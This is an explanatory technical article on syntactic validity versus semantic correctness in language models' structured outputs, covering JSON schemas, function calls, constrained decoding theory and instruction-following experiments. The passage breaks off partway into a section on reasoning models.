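# Semantic correctness and syntactic compliance in the structured outputs of language models

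## Structured outputs and the two ways they can be wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text, and much of that text now goes to other programs instead of to people. A shop's software may use a model to extract an order number and an amount from a customer's email. A coding assistant may use one to produce a file name and a replacement for one line of code. People can read an answer in almost any format, but a program needs particular fields in particular places, and it stops or works incorrectly when they are missing. *Structured output* is model output that must follow a format a program can read, such as a data record, a function call or a plan in a formal planning language.

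A structured output has to meet two demands. *Syntactic compliance*, or validity for short, means that the output follows the format. *Semantic correctness* means that the content is right, for example that the answer is true, the arguments match the request, or the plan reaches its goal. An output can meet either demand without meeting the other.

### Tokens, JSON, schemas and grammars

A model works on *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few symbols together. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this loop ensures that the output follows a required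 format. As OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) points out, an unconstrained model can produce a curly brace at any point, even where it makes the output invalid.

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is one of the most common formats for passing data between programs. A JSON object is a list of names and values between curly braces. A value can be a string in quotation marks, a number, true, false, null, a list in square brackets or another object. A refund might be written as `{"order_id": "70412", "amount": 18.50}`. The official standard, TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, deliberately defines only this notation, so the sender and the receiver have to agree on what the names and values mean. The standard does not require the names in an object to be different, so an object with two conflicting amounts is still conforming JSON.

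A *schema* is a machine-readable statement of which fields, types and values an output may contain, for example that a refund must have an `order_id`, which is a string, and an `amount`, which is a number. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, which cannot contain arbitrary code and so cannot express some relationships between pieces of data. JSON Schema's *What is a schema?* therefore says to expect any validation of complex data to have a structural phase and then a semantic phase, with the semantic checks written in an ordinary programming language. For example, checking a refund against what the customer paid for order 70412 requires looking up the order, which a schema cannot do.

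A *grammar* is a set of rules that generates every well-formed string of a language and no others. In the grammar of JSON, an object is a pair of braces containing either nothing or a list of members; a list of members is one member, or a member followed by a comma and another list of members; and a member is a string, a colon and a value. No rule allows a comma directly before the closing brace, so a trailing comma is an error. Because a value can itself be an object, objects can be nested to any depth. Context-free grammars can express this nesting, but finite-state machines, the simpler device behind most regular expressions, generally cannot, which is why OpenAI chose to convert each schema into a context-free grammar.

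### The life of a function call

In a *function call*, or tool call, a model names a function and its arguments for a program to run. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, lists issuing refunds among its example uses. The developer begins by describing the function. In the layout that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses, a refund tool could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "submit_refund",
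  "description": "Refund a customer for all or part of one order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The last setting forbids any field that the schema does not list.

This description reaches the model as text. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template, which contains a statement that tools are available, formatting instructions, the definitions, and then any instructions the developer has added. OpenAI also inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of a conversation, in a syntax it has trained its models on. The customer's message comes after all this.

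The call the model returns is also text. In *Better Models*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) describes the mechanism as rather crude. The model is trained to emit certain markers, followed by the function's name and arguments, and the provider's server or the client software recognises the markers and reads the rest as a call. Unless something constrains the output, the model is only following a learned convention.

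The call then goes to the *harness*, the software around the model that offers it tools, checks its calls and runs them. The harness receives a record with an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. It checks the arguments against the schema, runs `submit_refund`, and sends the result back under the same identifier. The model then continues and may write a confirmation to the customer. If the check fails, the harness can send an error message instead. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example that reports a missing required parameter, and states that Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Often, then, the only consequence of a rejected call is that it uses extra time and tokens.

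### Three tests, four outcomes

It is easy to confuse whether an output parses, meaning that a JSON reader can read it, with whether it satisfies the schema or whether its content is right. General-purpose software can check parsing and schema compliance for any task, but judging the content takes something specific to the case, such as a known answer, a database or a person who checks.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) applies the tests in that order to data that models extract from documents. In one example, the source supports the occupations "country music artist" and "composer", and the model returns "American country music artist" and "composer". This output passes every schema validator but fails the paper's main measure, which requires an exact match. Whether it is wrong depends on the definition of "right", since many readers would accept the extra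 word.

One example can illustrate all the combinations. Suppose a customer writes that one of the two mugs in order 70412 arrived broken and asks for a refund of its price, $18.50. The whole order cost $37.

| Arguments in the call | Format | Content | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"order_id": "70412", "amount": 18.50}` | valid | right | Runs the refund; the customer gets $18.50 |
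| `{"order_id": "70412", "amount": "18.50"}` | invalid | right | Rejects the call, because the amount is a string, and asks again; or repairs it |
| `{"order_id": "70412", "amount": 37.00}` | valid | wrong | Runs the refund; the customer gets twice what was due |
| `{"order": "70412", "amount": "37.00"}` | invalid | wrong | Rejects the call over the field name and the type |

The *right but invalid* call parses but fails the schema. If the model had put a polite sentence before the opening brace, the call would have failed at parsing instead. How much such errors matter depends on the harness. Ronacher reports that newer Claude models called the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding harness, with the correct replacement text but added made-up fields such as `requireUnique`. Pi rejected those calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, silently drops unexpected fields and accepts several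 alternative names for the expected ones, so the same error would have gone unnoticed there.

A *valid but wrong* call passes validation. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the request was for a 30-minute meeting and the model produced a valid calendar entry of 180 minutes. Extra code can catch some of these errors. For example, a rule that no refund may exceed the order total would stop a payment of $185, but not one of $37. Where possible, it is better to give the model fewer chances to be wrong. OpenAI advises developers whose program already has the order number to drop that parameter and let the program supply it.

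The call that is both invalid and wrong moves no money, but retrying it can. The error message mentions a field name and a type, and a retry that fixes only those two faults produces the valid but wrong call for $37, which the harness runs. Retries help with invalid JSON, as Ray notes, but they don't correct a valid answer that is wrong.

Researchers also score these combinations differently. Singh and colleagues set every content score to zero when an output fails to parse or breaks the schema, so a correct but invalid answer scores the same as nonsense. That is fair to a developer whose program would have crashed, but it doesn't show whether the model solved the problem. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) try to recover the answer by other means when parsing fails, because they wanted to measure reasoning separately from formatting.

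### Ways to obtain a format

The simplest way to get structured output is to describe the format in the prompt, perhaps with an example. This can be done with any model, and the model usually follows the format, but it is not guaranteed to.

A *JSON mode* guarantees, apart from a few edge cases, that the output parses. It does not guarantee any particular schema, so an object with the wrong fields can get through. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that the prompt must still ask for JSON, or the model may emit whitespace until it reaches its length limit. JSON allows whitespace before a value, so the mode does not block it.

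*Strict mode* enforces a schema while the model generates. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking system needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode the model might supply `"two"` or `"2"`, but with it the field holds the integer 2. Providers support only part of JSON Schema, and the first request with a new schema is slower because the server has to process it. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also lists a limit of 20 strict tools per request. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Willison, gave the delay and the unsupported schemas as reasons for leaving strict mode off by default. He added that strict mode makes failures rarer but more catastrophic, because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

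Finally, a program can check the output afterwards and ask the model again if the check fails. This can catch errors that a schema cannot, since ordinary code can query the order database, but each retry adds delay and cost. Developers often combine the methods. For instance, Anthropic's strict schemas do not support a minimum or maximum for a number, so its software libraries move the limit into the field's description, where it guides the model but is not enforced. Some of the libraries then check the finished response against the original limit. OpenAI's schemas do support numerical limits, so a shop could cap refunds during generation, for example at $200.

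### What constrained decoding guarantees

Strict mode uses *constrained decoding*, which at each step of generation blocks every token that would break the grammar or schema. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual loop. Before each new token, a completion engine checks which candidate tokens could follow the text so far without violating the constraints. It returns a mask, a list with a one or zero for each token in the vocabulary. The software then sets the probability of every failing token to zero and samples from the rest. How this masking affects the model's probabilities is part of the theory of why form and meaning compete.

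Suppose the model has written the refund call up to the colon after `"amount"`. The schema requires a number, so the mask allows a digit next but blocks an opening quotation mark, even if the model gave the quotation mark the highest probability. This prevents the model from writing the string `"18.50"`. But the mask doesn't distinguish between 18.50 and 37.00, because both are numbers. It constrains the order number even less, because a string can contain nearly any characters.

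*ChopChop* (2025) defines two properties of constrained decoders. A decoder is *sound* if every string it produces satisfies the constraint, and *complete* if it can produce every string that satisfies the constraint. Both properties concern only whether strings satisfy the constraint, so a decoder can have both and still output the wrong refund amount every time. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that syntactic constraints in general leave out context, complex rules and meaning. More ambitious decoders try to account for some of these.

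Even the guarantee about form has exceptions. An output that reaches the length limit is cut off. A model may refuse a request on safety grounds, and the refusal may not fit the schema. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list.

A constraint can also exclude the right answer. If a grammar allows only a list of tool names, the model cannot decline to call a tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) investigates this problem. A customer who only asks how refunds work should get an explanation, but this grammar forces the model to produce a call. OpenAI similarly warns that when the input is unrelated to the schema, the model still tries to fill the fields and may invent their contents. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in that case.

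### Two directions of failure

When the required format is not enforced, a language model may produce correct content that breaks the format. Enforcing the format can prevent this, but the content may then be wrong.

One hypothesis is that models favour content over format, so they give up the format first when nothing enforces it. Ronacher's edit calls fit this hypothesis, but Ronacher suspects a different cause, which is training in a forgiving harness that didn't penalize stray fields. Models can also produce many valid objects with the wrong content from a prompt alone, without enforcement, as the small models that Ray tested did. To support the hypothesis, an experiment has to score the content of both valid and invalid outputs, and show that format errors increase as the task gets harder while content errors do not.

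Claims that enforcement damages content also need care, because enforcement can increase the number of valid but wrong calls without changing any content. Suppose that of 100 calls made without enforcement, 60 are valid and right, 10 are invalid but right, 10 are valid but wrong, and 20 are invalid and wrong. If strict mode repairs every format and changes no content, the result is 70 calls that are valid and right and 30 that are valid but wrong. The number of valid but wrong calls has tripled, but the content is right in 70 calls both before and after.

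The safer comparison is with a *free-form baseline*, the same model's performance on the same task with no format requested. Lee and colleagues define the *format tax* as that baseline minus performance when a format is required. A positive tax means that the content got worse, but not whether the blocked tokens or the request for a format caused the loss. In their tests of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, most of the loss appeared with the request alone. Most of the recent closed models they tested lost little or nothing.

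## Theoretical arguments on why format and meaning compete

Researchers have proposed several reasons why format and meaning compete, which would lead to different failures. An exact format is easy to break, and training may do little to prevent small slips, so without enforcement a model would often give correct answers in an invalid format. Enforcing the format changes which answers the model gives, and a strict format may leave it no room to work out its answer. Either effect would produce valid outputs with wrong answers.

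### Why small slips add up

A model can tell a customer that $18.50 is on its way in many different sentences, but far fewer strings satisfy the schema of the refund call. JSON does allow some variation, such as spaces between elements and different ways of writing the same number (`18.50`, `18.5` and `1.85e1`). But a missing quotation mark can make the whole object unreadable, while a missing comma in an email hardly ever matters.

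Even a low error rate per token can make many long outputs invalid. Suppose an output contains 300 structural tokens, such as braces, quotation marks, colons and field names, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. All 300 are then right with probability 0.999^300, or about 74%. With a probability of 0.9999 per token, the figure is 97%. Cutting the error rate per token to a tenth therefore reduces the share of invalid outputs from 26% to 3%.

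Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a more general version, in which an output is acceptable if it lies within a chosen tolerance of the right one. If every step has a probability of at least ε of pushing an acceptable output outside the tolerance, then an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL). For ε = 0.001 and L = 300, this bound is again 74%. The bound depends on the tolerance, because a single wrong token makes the output unacceptable when every token has to match, while a synonym or a paraphrase is still acceptable when only the meaning has to match. The same model can therefore fail often on form and rarely on meaning, which is the right but invalid pattern.

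The proof assumes that later tokens cannot undo an error. This is true of format errors, because once a text is no longer the beginning of any valid string, nothing the model adds can make it valid. It is less true of errors in meaning, because a model that has stated the wrong amount in prose can correct itself in the next sentence.

The simple calculation unrealistically assumes that errors are independent, and dropping this assumption can change the result a lot. An average error rate of 0.001 per token means an average of 0.3 errors in a 300-token output. If errors are independent, 74% of outputs are valid. That is close to the worst case of 70%, which occurs when no output contains more than one error. If the errors are all concentrated in one output in a thousand, which is wrong at every token, 99.9% of outputs are valid.

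Real errors tend to cluster. Models train on correct text, but when they generate, they continue from their own text, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that the resulting errors can grow almost with the square of the length. One error is enough to make an output invalid, so later errors in the same output don't affect its validity. For a given average error rate, more outputs are therefore valid when errors cluster.

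Tokens also differ in how risky they are. *EARL* (2025) measures the *entropy* at each token in model-written Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Entropy is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It was close to zero at tokens the grammar largely dictates, such as `endmodule`, and higher at points where the structure could go several ways, such as an `if`. This suggests that most structural tokens carry little risk, although a model can be confidently wrong.

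Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a formula with two error rates:

```
P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)
```

Here n is the number of tokens, and k is the number of key tokens, where the model makes a consequential choice. The error rates are e_key at key tokens and e_non at the rest. If 15 of the 300 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have an error rate of 0.001%, the output is valid 86% of the time. Doubling its length without adding key tokens lowers that by less than half a percentage point, whereas with the uniform rate of 0.1% it would fall from 74% to 55%. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis, not a derivation, and they draw mainly on studies of ordinary text. But it fits the invalid edit calls that Ronacher reported, in which the model's bad choice was to add a field. The number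 of key choices may predict failures better than length does. In JSON, these choices probably include whether to open with a brace or a polite sentence, whether a value is a string or a number, and whether to close the object.

The compounding argument explains why a format is fragile, but it does not show that form and meaning compete in the strict sense, because a model could improve its formatting without losing any accuracy. The argument also applies to content that must be exact. If a model gets one digit of the order number 70412 wrong, it refunds the wrong order. The argument therefore predicts correct but invalid outputs mainly where the content can vary without becoming wrong, as in a summary or an explanation.

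It also suggests why enforcement works so well on form. A program can usually check brackets, types and field names from the text so far. Majumdar gives this as the reason constrained decoding works for code, JSON and database queries but not for creative writing, where the quality of a word may depend on words the model has not yet written.

### What training rewards

A model might learn to avoid even rare formatting errors if training penalised them heavily. One conjecture is that training usually doesn't, so models learn to prioritise content over format. The argument for this conjecture differs for each stage of training.

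In *next-token prediction*, the first stage, the model is trained on existing text and incurs a loss of −ln p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A structural token with a probability of 0.999 adds 0.001 to the loss, so the 300 structural tokens together add 0.30. A single word with a probability of one half adds 0.69. Predicting every structural token with certainty would therefore lower the loss by less than predicting that one word with certainty, even though the format errors would make a quarter of outputs unusable. The loss contains no term for whether a finished object parses. Training still puts some pressure on the model to get the format right, and most of the JSON that models train on presumably parses.

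Developers then often train models on *human preferences* by having people compare answers. These people may not notice a missing bracket, or may not care about it. Finally, in *reinforcement learning* on task success, a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. How strongly this training favors valid formats depends on the scoring program. Suppose the program gives 1 point for right content and subtracts a penalty λ for an invalid format. Two attempts with the same right content, one valid and one invalid, then differ in score by λ. If the program accepts the right answer anywhere in the text, whatever the format, λ is zero and training does not favor the valid attempt.

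A lenient reward, which counts right content even when the format is invalid, matters most when a model cannot fully satisfy the demands of both content and format. For example, a model might be able to learn either of two habits. The first gives right content 80% of the time and a valid format 90% of the time. The second gives right content 75% of the time and is always valid. A lenient reward favours the first, by 0.80 to 0.75. A reward given only for outputs that are both valid and right favours the second, by 0.75 to 0.72, if format errors are equally common among right and wrong answers. Lenient rewards should therefore lead to right but invalid outputs. By the same logic, a reward for validity alone would give no reason to prefer right content, and could lead to valid but wrong outputs.

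The evidence for this conjecture is indirect. Ronacher suspects that newer Claude models learned to add stray fields from a harness that tolerated them, which would be an instance of it if true. Lee and colleagues could not determine whether the recent closed models that resisted the format tax did so because of training on structured output, other training or scale. Enforcing a JSON grammar on one of those models, GPT-5.4-nano, left its accuracy close to the baseline, but enforcing a grammar for XML, a data format that marks fields with named tags, cut its accuracy on mathematics problems by 59 percentage points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra, instead of doing the calculation. With the same XML prompt and grammar, it scored 29.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues think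 the likely cause is that training on structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

If so, training strongly affects how well a model handles a format. But we can't tell from the example what the training rewarded, and the failures were in content rather than form. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different penalties for format errors and score both the form and content of their outputs.

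### How masking distorts the choice

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that constrained decoding does not, in general, produce what the model would have written if it had happened to write something valid.

Let P(t | x) be the model's probability for token t after the text x. The two ways of choosing the next token are then:

```
masking:       Q_mask(t | x) = P(t | x) · v(xt) / Σ_u P(u | x) · v(xu)

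conditioning:  Q_cond(t | x) = P(t | x) · c(xt) / Σ_u P(u | x) · c(xu)
```

The sums run over every token u in the vocabulary. In the masking formula, v(xt) is 1 if at least one valid string begins with xt, and 0 otherwise. In the conditioning formula, c(xt) is the probability that the model would produce a valid string if it continued from xt without constraints. Park and colleagues call this the *expected future grammaticality*. Masking replaces c with 1 wherever c is above zero, so it treats a token that almost never leads to a valid ending the same as one that almost always does.

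Conditioning whole outputs on validity gives each valid string w its original probability P(w) divided by the total probability of all valid strings, and gives each invalid string zero probability. Letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid output gives the same distribution, but this is very slow when most outputs are invalid.

An example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the refund call also has a `reason` field, which must be `damaged`, `late` or `returned`. The customer's mug arrived broken, and the model tends to write "received broken", which is not on the list. Its first token is `re` with probability 0.9. The only valid ending from there is `returned`, which the model completes with probability 0.01. With probability 0.1 it starts with `damaged` instead, and then it ends validly with probability 0.9.

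| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Masking picks it | Conditioning picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `re` | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B: `damaged` | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

A valid value begins with each first token, so the mask allows both and leaves their probabilities at 90% for `re` and 10% for `damaged`. After `re`, the mask blocks everything except `returned`, and the call records the wrong reason. In 1,000 attempts by the same model without the mask, about 900 would start with `re`, and 9 of those would end validly. About 100 would start with `damaged`, and 90 of those would end validly. Of the 99 valid attempts, 90 would give the right reason.

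Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only `00000` and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The masked model ended its string with a 1 only 30% of the time. It started with 0 about half the time, which left `00000` as the only valid string. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same grammar to a model that assigns equal probability to all 32 five-digit strings. The grammar accepts 17 of them, so conditioning gives `00000` a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

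Masking also does no harm when c has the same value for every token the mask allows, because c then cancels out of the conditioning formula and the two rules agree. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that they agree only in this case. After `"amount":`, for instance, a number that starts with 1 and a number that starts with 3 are probably about equally likely to end validly, so masking should barely affect the choice between 18.50 and 37.00. The danger is greater with short lists of permitted values and with nested structures, where one token can rule out most of the endings the model would have written.

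Nie and colleagues measured the difference for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on small JSON languages with between 3 and 24 permitted strings. The *total variation distance*, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. (It is 0.81 in the `reason` example.) In a separate test, a toy language model produced strings of balanced brackets, which averaged 5.85 symbols under masking and 2.77 under conditioning. A computer can list every valid string in these small languages, but not for a schema with a free-text field, so the size of the distortion in ordinary function calls remains uncertain.

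Masking changes the model's distribution as little as any restriction to the permitted tokens can, though only for one token at a time. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) quantifies this change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence at each step is −ln Z, where Z is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. It is 0.01 when Z is 0.99 and 4.6 when Z is 0.01. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) likewise identifies low probability on the permitted tokens as the source of distorted meaning.

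But making the smallest change at each step does not always produce the smallest total change. In the `reason` example, masking changes nothing at the first step, because it blocks neither of the likely tokens. If a single further step decides the ending, the change at that step is 4.6 after `re` and 0.1 after `damaged`. Masking picks `re` 90% of the time, so the average is 4.2. The total change under conditioning is only 2.3, because it makes a small change at the start and avoids the much larger one that masking has to make later.

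Computing c exactly is impractical for most formats because it requires adding up the model's probabilities over every possible continuation. Nie and colleagues prove that for context-free grammars in general, the problem is at least as hard as counting the valid strings of a given length. Some algorithms estimate c instead, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the one by Park and colleagues can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

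Even a perfect correction would not guarantee better answers, because conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, whether or not the most probable ones are correct. Suppose that the model rightly chooses `submit_refund` with probability 0.9 but then almost always adds a field that the schema forbids, so that its chance of a valid ending is 0.01. With probability 0.1 it wrongly chooses `close_ticket`, for which it follows the schema 90% of the time. The numbers are the same as before, but masking now does better because it keeps the right function 90% of the time and blocks the extra field, while conditioning picks the wrong function 91% of the time. Conditioning favours answers that the model formats easily, which may or may not be right. This may help explain why Park and colleagues found no strong effect of their correction on how many tasks the model solved.

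Masking can produce valid but wrong outputs, but it cannot explain a loss of accuracy that appears before any token is blocked. In the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested, asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format reduced it by another 1.6.

### Room to work out an answer

A strict format can also limit what a model is able to compute. A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Hard problems may need more sequential steps than the layers provide. A model can get extra steps by writing out intermediate results, since each new token triggers another pass through the layers with the earlier results as input. A format that permits only a short final answer prevents this.

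In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a theorem about TC0, a class of problems that can be solved by circuits of *threshold gates*. Each gate outputs 1 if at least some fixed number of its inputs are 1 (or, in another version, at most that number). For example, a single threshold gate can determine whether most of a million bits are 1. The number of gates in the circuit may grow with the input length, but no faster than some fixed power of it. The circuit's *depth*, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, must stay constant. A TC0 circuit can therefore perform many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. The theorem uses a *uniform* version of the class, in which one program with very little memory can generate the circuit for every input length.

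The theorem assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. It also assumes that the model is deterministic and that the grammar allows only a finite number of outputs. Under these conditions, uniform TC0 circuits can compute everything the constrained model can.

The proof uses the fact that a finite set of permitted outputs has a longest member, whose length of N tokens does not depend on the input. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a threshold circuit of constant depth C can reproduce one step of such a model. The mask only multiplies by ones and zeros, so the depth remains constant. Stacking the circuits for at most N steps gives a depth of about N × C, which is still constant.

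One problem probably beyond this limit is deciding whether a directed graph, such as a map of one-way streets, contains a route from one given point to another. This problem is among the hardest in NL, a class that contains TC0 and that complexity theorists widely believe to be larger. If NL is larger, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every graph when the grammar allows only "yes" and "no". *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about tree-structured questions, such as nested arithmetic, under a related assumption.

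The TC0 limit disappears when a model can write out intermediate steps before its answer. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that for any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, some constant-depth model can simulate it by writing one token per step, even with a grammar that enforces the final answer, as long as the grammar allows reasoning first. This proof shows that a suitable model exists, not that any trained model works this way, so it is a weaker result than the TC0 limit, which applies to every model that meets the assumptions.

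The theorem predicts valid but wrong outputs because the outputs are short, not because a mask is applied. A model that is prompted to answer "yes" or "no", with no mask, has the same limit. Experiments by Banerjee and colleagues fit this reading. They gave nine models mathematics word problems whose answers are formulas. Enforcing a grammar changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 percentage points compared with answering directly without one. Seven of the nine models were 2 to 8 points more accurate when they reasoned in free text first, without a grammar, than when the grammar was enforced. The experiments don't test the theorem itself, though, because formulas can be arbitrarily long, so the set of permitted outputs was infinite.

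The same gap affects most real schemas, because a single free-text field without a length limit allows infinitely many valid outputs. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to such grammars, and their proof fails there because no longest output exists. But an infinite grammar does not necessarily give a model useful room to reason. JSON permits unlimited whitespace, for instance, which a model would not be expected to use for reasoning. A finite grammar may also provide enough room in practice. Limiting a `reasoning` field to 2,000 characters keeps the number of outputs finite, so the theorem still applies, but 2,000 characters may be enough for the problems a given program sends. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit and does not establish the input size at which a particular model starts to fail.

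The order of the fields also matters. If a schema puts a yes-or-no `answer` field before a free-text `explanation` field, the model has to commit to its answer after only a few tokens. The argument from the proof therefore still applies to the answer, even though the grammar allows infinitely many outputs. Reversing the two fields lets the model work through the problem in the explanation before it commits to an answer.

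## Experiments that add a task and measure whether the format survives

If models fail at format before content, adding a task to a prompt should break its format rules before it makes the answers worse. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 test this or something close to it. Most of their rules are instructions for ordinary prose that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "end with this phrase", and few resemble a schema. No software enforces the rules during generation, so the results show how well models follow a format from instructions alone.

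### A second task in the same prompt

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) used 90 prompts from IFEval, a public test set in which each prompt combines a writing task with format rules that a program can check. One prompt asks for an article about conflict in sports teams, all in capital letters. The prompts cover 15 types of rule, with six prompts for each type. Below each prompt, Mittal added a second task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice exam question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five arithmetic word problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, answered over 8,000 prompts in all. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the format rule.

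| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Exam question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Article to summarise | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Compliance fell in every case. Mittal gives the range as 2–21%, although the drops in these averages run from about 1 to 19.5 percentage points. Adding more problems did not always lower compliance further, since DeepSeek and Llama complied more often with three problems than with one. The figures for five problems are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80% for o4-mini.

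The type of rule mattered more than the amount of work. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 for the other two models. Compliance with a rule to answer in JSON fell by 50 points for Llama but rose by 6 for o4-mini. Bans on certain words didn't lower any model's compliance, and a ban on commas lowered only DeepSeek's, by 11 points. Mittal attributes this to bans applying at every token, whereas a required ending matters only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else. Each type had only six prompts, though, so three more failures are enough to produce a 50-point drop.

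Many of the failures also have a simpler explanation, which is that the checker applied one task's format rule to the whole response. In one prompt, o4-mini had to write a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!", with no words after it, and then summarize a news article. It ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, as many people would have, but the checker counted this as a broken rule. In another case, it listed three names for a dog as three bullet points, as instructed, and then set out its arithmetic in a second bulleted list, so the checker found seven bullets.

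Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model completed the added task correctly but broke a rule it had kept without the task. In 44, the required ending came in the middle of the response. In 51, the model formatted the first part as asked and the second part differently, and in 19 it applied a rule for the whole response to one section only. In another 55, the model mostly dropped the rule when the subject changed, for example by avoiding commas in a rewritten sentence and then using two in the arithmetic.

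A program that expects JSON would reject a JSON object followed by a worked arithmetic problem, whatever the cause. But Mittal's main experiment cannot show whether a model abandoned the format because the work was too hard or because it took the format rule to cover only the first task.

### Reminders, and what the rule costs the answer

As a remedy, Mittal also tried a second version of the prompt that states the rule at the top under a heading in capitals, gives the added task, and ends with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, usually higher than with no added task.

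However, this version also leaves out the original writing task, so the model has only one task and it is clear what the rule covers. Responses were also shorter, averaging 317 tokens instead of 624 with one arithmetic problem. The improvement could come from the reminder, the heading, the lighter load or the clearer scope.

A smaller experiment by Mittal changes only the closing reminder. The models wrote a short paragraph under one, two, three or five rules, with up to three arithmetic problems added. The reminder raised the share of responses that kept every rule by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect varied widely between settings. With five rules, the reminder lowered DeepSeek's share by 30 points when there was one arithmetic problem and raised it by 30 when there were three, but each setting had only ten prompts. A reminder adds only one sentence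 to the prompt, so it is worth trying, but this experiment supports it much less strongly than the 90–100% figure does.

In the same study, o4-mini's accuracy in arithmetic reportedly fell from 93% on single problems without a format rule to 27% on sets of three problems with one. Mittal did not test sets of three without a rule, so it is unknown how much of the fall the rule caused. The model also scored 54% on sets of five, twice its score on sets of three, which is hard to explain by the number of problems. The scoring program compares the last number in the response with the right answer, an unreliable test when a response contains several answers.

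On single problems, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9%, DeepSeek's from 87.8% to 84.4%, and Llama's from 94.4% to 83.3%. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on exam questions and barely changed on trivia. Some of the drop on exam questions may also be a scoring error, because the program sometimes takes the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, and a response written all in capitals contains many such letters.

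With one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek lost more compliance (10.7 points) than accuracy (3.4 points), which fits the hypothesis that format fails before content. But o4-mini lost more accuracy (7.4 points) than compliance (2.5 points), as did Llama (11.1 and 7.0 points). The comparison is rough because Mittal measured compliance with the two-job prompt and accuracy with the reminder prompt, which puts more emphasis on the rule. Still, these results show no general tendency to preserve content over format.

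### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so any rule in the prompt is far back in the text by the time they reach the answer. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 such models 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school word problems to competition questions. Each problem came with one, two or three rules, such as a word limit, a required language or a fixed closing phrase. The model that did best at following the rules, Qwen3-14B, followed all of them in 50.7% of its responses.

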